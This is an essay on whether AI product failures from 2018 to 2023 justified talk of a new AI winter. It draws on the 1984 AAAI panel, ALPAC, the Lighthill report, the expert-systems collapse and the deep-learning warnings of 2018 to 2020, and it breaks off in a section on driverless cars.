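# Did the failures of AI products from 2018 to 2023 warrant talk of a new AI winter?

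## What an AI winter is and what would count as one

An AI winter is a long slump in artificial intelligence, in which funding dries up, companies lose interest and researchers leave or give their work another name. The best-known one came after 1987, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which are programs that reason from if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Between about 2018 and 2023 several heavily promoted AI products failed, and commentators asked whether another winter was coming. IBM sold off much of Watson Health, the business meant to bring its quiz-winning computer into hospitals. Babylon, a British company whose app questioned patients about their symptoms, became insolvent. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their driverless-car venture, and other driverless-car programmes shut or shrank. Zillow, an American property website, stopped buying houses at prices its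 software had helped set.

A product can fail without its whole field declining, so whether these failures warranted talk of a winter depends on what a winter is and how a failed product could help cause one.

### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" goes back to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. The association's magazine published the transcript as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not work, and Japan's rival Fifth Generation project would make no progress. Every start-up would fail and big companies would lose interest. Nobody would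 be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter". The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the name played on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", and wanted researchers to keep it unlikely by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

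Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. Large companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups and staffing many of them with people who had barely studied the subject. He thought these groups would produce less than their employers expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain about AI to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the DARPA officials who understood the research. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". On his account the quality of the technology hardly matters either, since AI might deliver everything but take longer than the companies had allowed.

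Ron Ohlander, who was at DARPA, expected a shakeout among the expert-system companies and the makers of specialised machines, but thought government money would continue and probably grow. Ohlander based this on three years at a Navy electronics command, where practically every computing project ran into trouble but the government kept buying because there were enough key successes among the failures. When someone in the audience recalled that DARPA had cut back its speech-recognition research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil". But DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987.

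Popular accounts describe the meeting differently. IndiaAI's *Exploring the impact of AI winter in AI history*, for example, reports that Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, warned business there that disappointment was unavoidable. The transcript doesn't list Minsky as a speaker. It mentions him only when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop describes a separate seminar that Isaac Asimov had organised that week. The error matters a little because it makes a debate look like a prediction. The person who described the winter thought it improbable, the funder in the room expected budgets to rise, and only Schank explained how the money might disappear. The record therefore shows roughly the opposite of what people claim when they cite the panel as proof that insiders see winters coming.

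### From a failed product to a winter

Schank's route generalises into an argument with four steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Products fail. The evidence here is the case report: what a company promised, what the system did and why the company gave it up. The reason matters, since AI projects also fail for the ordinary reasons that sink other software, as Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, points out in a comparison of the expert-systems boom with the present one.
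2. Buyers and funders conclude that AI in general does not work. Company surveys bear on this, and so do the words that sellers choose. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 magazine article, recalls that the phrase had once "worked magic" with venture capitalists and then became poison, so that companies found it wise to hide the AI in their products.
3. Funders withdraw money across the whole field. Investment totals and government budgets show whether they have.
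4. Research slows. Here one can count papers and researchers, or track scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, used attendance at AI conferences, which shot up in the mid-1980s.

Any move from one step to the next can fail, including the first. In AIhub's *Can we avoid another “AI winter”?* (2020), a conversation among seven AI researchers, Steve Hanson of Rutgers University observed that companies were applying deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) to nearly everything, and that "just by chance, some of this is going to fail". Hanson expected the failures to damage AI's reputation. But if a broad boom always produces some failures, we can learn little from a list of them without knowing how many products did not fail.

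John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose R1 program configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, disputed on the 1984 panel that disappointment would lead to withdrawal. He said customers might overrate the tasks that AI could do, underrate the training that builders needed, assume that every project would succeed, or assume that a successful system would never make a mistake. In every case, he argued, disappointed people would become better informed and carry on, so long as some of the systems proved useful. A member of the audience objected that the companies with the least experience had the highest hopes and much of the money. The winter that followed counts against McDermott's forecast. His argument holds up better as an account of what a winter requires, which is that too few systems prove useful for buyers to tolerate the failure of the rest.

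Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to products. Haigh lists both Reagan-era budget cuts and disappointing projects among the causes of DARPA's retreat. A fall in funding after a run of failures therefore does not prove that the failures caused it.

As for the last step, research may carry on without the money or the attention. Haigh's later column on the slump, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, is subtitled "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." Schank feared the opposite, that research would thin out while money was plentiful. An official at the defence research agency had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on, because companies were hiring them all to build products.

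### Which winter?

People who argue about whether an AI winter is coming often mean different things by the term. In the AIhub conversation, Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt distinguished three senses: overheated expectations cool, funding falls, or progress stops. Hanson replied that the second is the usual sense, "when funding dries up in all directions", and called shrinking government funds "a serious bio-marker".

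Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, used a much less demanding definition in *AI and Its New Winter* (2020). He described a winter as the stage at which technology, business and the media "cool down" and come to terms with what AI can really do. Investments "become more discerning" and journalists move on to another fashion. In February 2020, he said that such a winter was on its way.

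If newspapers lost interest in AI and investors became choosier about driverless cars, but total investment in AI rose and systems kept improving, that year could well count as a winter by Floridi's definition. It would not by Hanson's, and a person who took "winter" to mean "no progress" would call it a good year. All three could agree on every fact. Much of the dispute over 2018 to 2023 is likewise about what "winter" means, and a warning that sounds like a forecast of collapse may predict only that people will calm down.

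Some definitions combine these senses, which adds to the confusion. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) defines a winter as a period of reduced "funding, interest, and progress", then shows that the three can diverge. It collects sixteen published charts of AI's history and rescales each to run from +10 at its highest point to −10 at its lowest. The charts generally present 1995 to 2010 as a winter, yet the second half of that period saw a research boom around the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by programs that could reason about them. Because every chart's lowest point becomes −10, however mild its worst years were, the combined curve records reputation and can't show how much money or research was lost.

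The funding sense is the best main test because it is closest to what Drew McDermott described in 1984, and people can check it against budgets and investment totals. It is also strict enough to justify a word as alarming as "winter". By this test, an AI winter is a fall in funding across the whole AI field that lasts for years and leads to a loss of people and research. Cooler expectations may cause a winter and stalled progress may result from one, but neither is a winter by itself. The test can give different results in different countries. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the American field was contracting.

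### Four things that resemble a winter

| Event | What falls or stops | How it can happen without an AI winter |
|---|---|---|
| Burst bubble | Share prices and company valuations | Investors lose money on firms whose technology people go on using |
| Hype-cycle trough | A technology's reputation | Spending rises while enthusiasm sinks |
| Sector downturn | Money and interest in one application, such as driverless cars or digital health | Investors move to other uses of AI |
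| Technical plateau | Improvement on measured tasks | Customers keep paying for what already works |

The dot-com crash is the hard case for any such scheme. In the late 1990s, investors bid up the shares of internet companies far beyond what the companies' later earnings could justify. From 2000, prices collapsed, many of the firms closed, and new funding was scarce for several years, but the number of people online kept growing. Someone who looked only at funding for internet start-ups in 2002 might have declared an internet winter, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the internet itself was failing.

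Both sides of the argument about AI can use the internet as an example. Menzies likened the AI boom of the 1980s to the dot-coms because unrealistic expectations drove both. Senator describes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, which is the winter. The second is realism, in which the bubble deflates slowly and the technology settles into modest, well-understood uses. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University had hoped for something similar in 1984, and called it an "AI dusk". The third is explosion, in which the technology meets the expectations and changes the world, as the internet did after its "growing pains".

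The public kept using the internet after its investors pulled out, while most companies could not keep their expert systems running. Michael Littman of Brown University relied on the same distinction in the AIhub conversation, saying that AI's large-scale use protected it against the worst outcomes of a winter. Use is therefore worth watching alongside funding. Funding can still be the test for a winter, but even a real winter would not show that the technology had failed.

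The hype cycle deserves more suspicion than the other three. The research firm Gartner introduced it in 1995. It traces a technology's reputation from a trigger up to a "peak of inflated expectations", down into a "trough of disillusionment", and then up a gentler slope to a plateau of productive use. Commentators like it because it treats bad news as a stage on the way to success. The evidence that technologies follow this path is thin. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for the pattern and reported "incongruences". The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. However, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis in which most of 151 emerging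 technologies followed the general shape, though the 151 did not include generative AI.

It is also hard to tell where on the curve a technology stands. Senator put generative AI just short of the peak, whereas Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places it past the peak, in a period of heavy investment. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports on a study of public data that found its popularity still growing. The three judgements may date from different months, but even if they didn't, there is no agreed measurement to settle the matter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also stress that AI is a shifting collection of techniques, each with its own ups and downs. Someone looking for a trough can therefore nearly always find one, but it won't show whether money is leaving the field.

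### Early and late signals

Some signs of an AI winter appear before funding falls, and others only long afterwards. One early sign came at the 1984 panel, about three years before the collapse. An audience member who worked for one of the fifty largest American companies told Schank that the firm was already moving from the term "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'". But the same employee described the change as managing expectations, and predicted steady demand for practical applications. At the time, nobody could have told whether the company was backing away from AI or just being sensible about it.

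How often books mention artificial intelligence is a late signal of a slump. Haigh found that by 2010 the rate had dropped to less than a third of its 1980s peak. It was still falling then, shortly before deep learning revived the field. The drop is good evidence that a slump took place, but it would have been useless as a warning.

People who warned of a winter in 2019 or 2020 had only early signals to go on, and early signals produce false alarms. To judge how well dropped labels and cancelled products predict a winter, one would have to count the times they occurred and no winter followed. Histories of AI winters tend to leave those cases out because they start from the winters.

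## What happened in the earlier downturns

Popular histories describe two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 into the 1990s. The second certainly happened, but the first is doubtful. People usually blame the first on a report about machine translation, a report about British AI, and a policy change at ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972). These had different causes and hurt different researchers.

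### Machine translation

In the 1950s and early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on translation by computer, mainly so that Americans could read Russian documents. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed an advisory committee, ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) mostly reads like a purchasing review, though people remember it as an attack on a technology. The committee decided that the agencies had wanted something practical, so it compared computers with human translators on quality, speed and cost. In one study, people reading raw machine output about physics were 21% slower than people reading a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document,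 largely because human editors had to correct the output. Outside contractors usually took 65 days, plus a little over a day for each thousand words. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The committee added that it might have felt differently if anyone had urgently needed machine translation.

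Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But the decline had already begun. Projects at the University of Washington, Michigan and Harvard finished before the committee reported, and Georgetown's, which the committee singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Spending was also lower than people usually say. The committee put federal spending at $20 million over ten years, and Hutchins estimates that only $12–13 million of it went on machine translation in the United States.

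Hutchins thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor, but unfair to compare the output of general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration program that could handle little else. The committee remarked that the older sentences were easier to read.

Academy officials worried that funders would cancel computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers, along with translation, so they had Pierce add a plea for $2.5–3 million a year to support it. Their worry was reasonable, since few American institutions still had translation projects by 1967, as Nelson (1967) reported in Science. Hutchins recalls that for years researchers kept quiet about any interest in the subject.

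However, the damage was limited to one application, so this was a sector downturn. Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA funded the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously throughout the 1960s, and reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view of AI before deciding on a growing number of grant applications. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, to provide one. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

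The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into work on automation, work on the brain, and a "bridge" between them. Automation meant getting computers to do particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. The brain research used computers to model how people and animals see, remember and use language. Lighthill called the bridge "building robots", though it included programs that imitated human abilities in a toy setting, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. He thought automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than their practitioners had hoped. Robot building had gone so badly that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

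Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying possibilities, the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. With ten choices at each step, a ten-step plan has ten billion versions, and a computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill observed that the programs that coped did so because people had given them detailed knowledge of one kind of problem. He saw this as a setback for anyone hoping for general methods, but the builders of expert systems soon based a business on the same observation.

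John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, answered Lighthill in a debate at the Royal Institution. McCarthy pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. By McCarthy's account, which Menzies reprints, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows from the archives that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the council was worried about cost. Haigh goes further and says that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill said that his report had let the university reorganise its AI work successfully "while Michie moved to the sidelines". This fits Haigh's claim, but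 it shows only that Lighthill was content with the result, not that the council planned it. Agar also gives a reason unrelated to Michie, which is that Lighthill held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

Accounts of the damage differ. Menzies says the report led the government to end support for AI in nearly all British universities. According to an introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's text, research continued, but the academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Much of the long gap before Britain's next big effort traces back to the judgement of one funder. That effort grew out of a review meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme, a national computing initiative.

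### What ARPA cut

ARPA had reasons apart from Lighthill's report to become stricter. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how Lawrence Roberts, who took over the agency's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, so he and his successors had to defend it. That November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to research with a direct and apparent military use, though Haigh dates such a restriction to 1973. If the council has the date right, the pressure on American AI began more than three years before Lighthill's report and came from anger over the Vietnam War and the military's influence on universities.

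The losses were uneven. Money moved out of robotics, hurting the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. But the council says funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", though researchers there had to write more interim reports and produce more tangible results. People who were there disagree about whether Lighthill's report mattered. The sociologist James Fleck thought it and a later American review helped push money out of robotics, while the AI researcher Saul Amarel said "it didn't affect this country".

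Speech recognition lost all its funding. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, with a second five years planned, for systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed at the start how to test the systems. Some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and it was not renewed. Joseph Licklider, who had twice run the computing office, thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device. DRAGON, another program from the project, used statistics instead of rules about language. Its makers used that approach in a successful dictation program they sold in 1997, about twenty years after the agency stopped funding the work.

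### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh looked for signs that the AI community shrank in the 1970s and found that it grew. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what people now describe as the worst years, it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the growing popularity of computers doesn't fully explain the group's growth. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also increased through the decade, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

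A society's membership shows how many people are interested in a subject. A student or a programmer at a bank could join without a grant or a research post, so membership could triple while the most ambitious projects lost their funding. The experience of the elite laboratories can instead make a downturn look broader than it was. ARPA gave its big contracts to only a handful of places, and Haigh points out that the people there later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Histories of AI are therefore more likely to record setbacks at laboratories such as the Stanford Research Institute than progress at the many universities that never had an ARPA contract.

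The funding test requires a total of spending, which neither measure provides. The best evidence is the National Research Council's finding that money for the three largest American laboratories hardly fell, which is consistent with Haigh's membership figures. The period from 1966 to 1980 can fairly be described as a collapse in machine translation, a lost decade for British AI, and cuts to robotics and speech research in the United States. These losses were serious, but they did not amount to a winter across the field.

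### How expert systems worked

Expert systems were the reason for the boom that followed. The best-known early one, MYCIN, came from Stanford, where researchers worked on it from 1972 to 1980. It helped doctors to identify serious infections and choose antibiotics. One of its rules runs roughly like this:

> If the organism stains Gram-positive, and its cells are round, and they grow in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

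MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that ended in an identification and checked whether it had the facts those rules required. If a fact was missing, it looked for another rule that would supply it, or asked the doctor. MYCIN measured confidence in a conclusion on a scale where 1 means certain. If one rule supported a conclusion with a strength of 0.7 and a separate rule supported it with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN closed half of the gap between 0.7 and 1, giving 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

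The rules were stored separately from the program that applied them. This made the design commercially valuable, because anyone could replace the medical rules with others. The Stanford group removed the medical rules and called the result EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Companies sold similar products, known as shells. Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" filled them by interviewing an expert, writing candidate rules, running test cases, tracing each mistake back through the chain of rules, and returning to the expert for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the work, said a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's performance.

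An expert system could apply only the rules it contained. McCarthy called these systems "brittle" because a small advance in knowledge or a change in working practice could make one obsolete. Somebody then had to go back to the expert and start again.

### XCON

The showpiece was John McDermott's XCON, originally called R1. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in many combinations of parts, and someone had to turn each customer's order into a set of components that would fit and work together. XCON's first release did this with 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines reported that it cut delivery times by months, and DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

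By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, a generous estimate for the time, they would have cost less than $12 million a year. If the savings were anywhere near what DEC reported, they far exceeded that cost, although people often cite the number of staff as the reason the technology failed.

Few other companies had savings that large to offset the cost. Firms that bought an expert-system shell to make up for a shortage of experts found that they had to hire another kind of expert to maintain it, and the boom had already driven up those experts' wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which left the laboratory at about the same time and also had bold promises and university start-ups behind them. Oracle and other database companies became some of the world's most successful businesses,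 while most buyers of expert systems never developed the skills to use them well.

### The collapse

Governments had helped inflate the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded three companies, campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless Washington spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, committing $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. It assumed that AI methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. About 60% of the money was to go to industry.

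The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987. Lisp was the favourite programming language of American AI researchers, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly. Then general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, became good enough to do the same job for less. The collapse had more to do with this competition than with any failure of AI. The software could move to cheaper computers, and by 1992 buyers could choose from 29 expert-system shells for IBM-type personal computers.

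Cheaper hardware didn't save the corporate AI groups. Customers had begun to doubt whether expert systems were flexible enough, and the groups had the same staffing problem as everyone else. Some companies did well and carried on. According to a 1997 estimate, more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. That was enough to support some specialists, but the industry was far smaller than investors had expected.

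Meanwhile, DARPA's contractors were missing their milestones, partly because of problems with the AI itself and partly because it was hard to fit into larger military systems. When the agency dropped the land vehicle, it let Strategic Computing fade and turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction, without announcing that AI had failed.

Federal spending began to fall later than is commonly thought. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Research Council's tables and include Strategic Computing.

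| Federal money for AI research | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA alone | 78 | 112 | 179 | 180 | 187 |

Total funding stopped growing rapidly after 1986 and then barely kept ahead of inflation. But it had not fallen by 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The clearest sign of a later decline is DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which covered AI and other subjects and fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. These figures understate the funding that remained, because a separate applied programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995.

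Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after ten years, without producing the commercial machines that Feigenbaum's readers had feared. Its failure removed the foreign threat that had helped to justify American spending.

Conference attendance also fell. After the surge that Menzies charted, the American association's national conference shrank from a peak of several thousand people to a much lower level, where it held steady from 1995. The peak exaggerates the size of the research community, because by 1984 the meeting had started to feel like a trade show, and many of those who later stopped coming had probably been there to buy, sell or recruit. The technology continued to spread. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the patent rules account for some of the increase.

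The late 1980s still qualify as an AI winter in the United States. A commercial industry collapsed, the largest funder shifted to other priorities, and the slump lasted for years. But private buyers left first and the government followed slowly, so the downturn appeared in the federal budget only later.

### Medicine's part in it

MYCIN had one of the best test results of any expert system. Victor Yu and colleagues published the result in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. For ten cases of meningitis, they collected treatment recommendations from MYCIN and from nine human prescribers, including five specialists on Stanford's faculty. Eight outside experts judged the recommendations without knowing which came from the computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists.

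With eight judges and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings. It probably did about as well as the specialists. The judges rated prescriptions on paper, so the study could not show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

MYCIN never entered routine care. The usual explanations are practical problems that more accurate rules would not have solved. A doctor had to type in answers for about half an hour, because the program ran on a research computer with no link to the hospital's records. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so the doctor had to recognise that a case was suitable before consulting it. And nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed someone.

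MYCIN's failure to reach the wards probably didn't help to bring on the winter. The project finished in 1980, just before the boom, and investors still paid for the same design in other industries. If anything, MYCIN encouraged the boom, because people could cite it as a success and the shells were derived from it. The collapse started with computer makers, corporate AI groups and military contractors. Federal agencies outside defence, including the National Institutes of Health, raised their spending on AI from about $17 million in 1984 to $45 million in 1988, although those figures don't separate health from the rest. Some medical programs also lasted, and by 2003 Menzies could describe the automatic reading of electrocardiograms as routine.

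MYCIN is an imperfect precedent for medical AI disappointing people without harming the rest of the field. It was a university project, and nobody had advertised it to hospitals or built a business on it, as IBM later did with Watson Health.

### Conditions that came before the collapse

The computer scientist James Hendler, looking back in 2008, blamed the winter of the 1980s on three conditions that came together. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises them:

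1. The American government had cut funding for AI research in the 1970s. Hendler thought the effect took five to ten years to appear, because projects with approval ran their course.
2. AI lost credit for its successes. Expert systems worked in industry, but AI researchers "disowned" them and turned to problems on which they had made less progress.
3. The hardware for running AI became dramatically cheaper and easier to own, which upset the existing order in research.

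The point about hardware fits the Lisp machines well. The point about disowned successes explains why useful programs did so little for the field's reputation, and DEC's experience suggests that some of those successes were real. The funding argument is the weakest, because five to ten years after the mid-1970s is roughly 1980 to 1985, when funding was plentiful, and the largest laboratories had lost little to begin with. Cuts in the 1970s may still have left the companies of the 1980s with fewer new ideas to sell, but that would be hard to show.

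The events themselves suggest a longer list:

- Few funders. DARPA alone supplied about two thirds of federal money for AI research in 1988, and one British council could set back a whole country's research.
- Little revenue from working products. Much of the industry sold tools and machines to people who hoped to build something useful with them.
- Dependence on special hardware, which ordinary computers could overtake.
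- High upkeep. XCON needed its maintainers, and machine translation had needed human editors who wiped out the saving.
- Promises tied to dates. DARPA's vehicle had milestones to miss, and Lighthill could hold the forecasts of the 1950s against the results of 1972.

The five conditions are worth checking, but they can't support a forecast. They are drawn from at most two cases, one of which probably wasn't a winter. The cases also aren't independent, since the same agency and many of the same people were involved in both. All five conditions were already present in 1984, about three years before the boom ended, so they are little help in predicting when a downturn will begin. No one can tell which conditions mattered, because five conditions can combine in 32 ways and the history of AI before 2018 includes at most two of those combinations.

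## The warnings of 2018 to 2022

People who warned of an AI winter after 2018 made claims about what deep learning could do, how much the public and investors expected of it, and where funding would go. Most of the warnings did not separate these claims, even though one could be right and another wrong, so a writer who was right about driverless cars could seem right about the whole field.

### Was deep learning running out of results?

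In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski published the best-known warning, a blog post titled *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), which drew nearly a quarter of a million views. He compared newer neural networks with AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom in 2012 by doing far better than its rivals on ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Piekniewski guessed that some newer networks had a thousand times as many, and asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred times.

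He argued that, outside games, extra computation would achieve little without far more data, and that nobody had the data. OpenAI had published a chart of the computation used to train well-known systems. The image classifiers on it had more or less stopped improving by the time they used 100 times as much as AlexNet. The systems that used the most, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, could do so only because they produced their own training data by playing games.

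Flat scores on ImageNet are weak evidence for this. A program that already labels nearly every picture correctly can't become a hundred times better, and Piekniewski himself wrote that AlexNet had essentially solved the test. The point about data was better, but it depended on there being no other large supply. Large language models were soon trained on one, the text on the internet.

Piekniewski also looked for signs of fading enthusiasm. Andrew Ng, a prominent promoter of deep learning, had gone from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018, but by the same count he had posted only 0.32 a day in 2015, when the boom was well under way. From this and his other evidence, Piekniewski predicted a winter that, like a stock-market crash, was almost certain to come but impossible to time. He said he had no idea how deep it would be.

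Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had made a more careful case that January in *Deep Learning* (2018). He argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples but badly on others. In a 1997 experiment, he had trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, but had shown them only even numbers, which always end in 0. Given 15 (1111), they would answer 14 (1110). Newer networks had similar trouble. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to the passages in a question-answering test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

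Marcus concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and should be supplemented with other methods, not abandoned. He thought it especially unsuited to open-ended language, but large language models, which are deep learning systems, became good at conversation and writing. His observation about unfamiliar cases has held up better. It describes what researchers now call distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

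An early reply to the warnings, The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*, objected that nobody claimed to have found the final method and that deep learning might be just getting started. The reply was as vague as the warnings but turned out to be closer to the truth.

Some insiders agreed with the critics. François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular deep-learning toolkit, said in 2018 that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, but that progress was the slowest in five years. In late 2019 Facebook's director of AI told Wired that companies couldn't expect to keep advancing just by building larger systems. He said that "in many ways we already have" hit the wall, and Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* repeated the remark as evidence of a coming winter. Such remarks deserve more weight than an outsider's, because people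 at Google and Facebook had good reason to sound cheerful. But the prediction about larger systems was wrong, because they continued to improve.

### Had people expected too much?

When the BBC asked researchers in January 2020 whether an AI winter was close, many thought the excitement had gone too far. In the BBC's *Researchers*, Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, said that some companies with an interest in doing so had overhyped AI's abilities. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau". Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University liked the term "AI autumn", and several others agreed, since companies were investing billions and more breakthroughs seemed likely. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought the industry was still in its "wonder years", and Google's DeepMind said researchers had barely begun.

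An "autumn" is hard to confirm because the word could mean either that expectations were settling gently or that something worse was coming. A plateau is easier to check because AI systems would have had to stop improving. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, later that year. Such models changed conversational AI, Rieser's own subject, more than any other field.

Floridi wrote a month after the BBC's article and treated the next winter as predictable. He argued that people have always wanted something that would do everything for them, so they keep expecting it of AI and being disappointed. He worried that people would overreact to this disappointment and throw out useful tools along with the illusions. A winter in his sense required journalists to lose interest in AI, but they became more interested. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reprints his August 2023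 complaint that news coverage of generative AI was "literally constant".

The warnings also drew on one another. Floridi cited the BBC's article and three pieces from 2019 about a possible winter, and Piekniewski reported that the BBC, Bloomberg and Forbes had all picked up his post. Anyone who counted the articles in 2020 would therefore have overestimated how many people had reached the conclusion independently.

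Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, offered the fullest explanation of why experts keep promising too much. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed four mistakes:

1. Treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats an old joke that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
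2. Assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Often the reverse holds, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Computers took to chess long before they could walk across a room, because people don't notice how much work their brains do in seeing and moving.
3. Naming programs and tests after human abilities. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a high score sounds like proof that the program can read. An IBM executive claimed that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds.
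4. Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power could reproduce it without a body, emotions or a social life.

The third mistake is the most useful for understanding the failed products, since a hospital told that a program can "read" may expect it to understand text as a colleague would, when it only matches text. The four mistakes explain why people expect too much of AI, but not why experts sometimes expect too little. Mitchell predicted that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue", but gave no date or trigger. Only a later loss of confidence and funding could confirm her prediction, and ChatGPT arrived about a year and a half after she wrote.

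### From one industry to the whole field

Piekniewski and Marcus both thought driverless cars might cause AI to lose funding, which technical limits and high hopes don't do by themselves. Marcus wrote that if the cars proved unsafe, or never managed without a driver, the whole field could suffer "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". Piekniewski thought the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 had done more than anything else to puncture the bubble. That October, *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018) also cited delays at Tesla, Cruise and Waymo.

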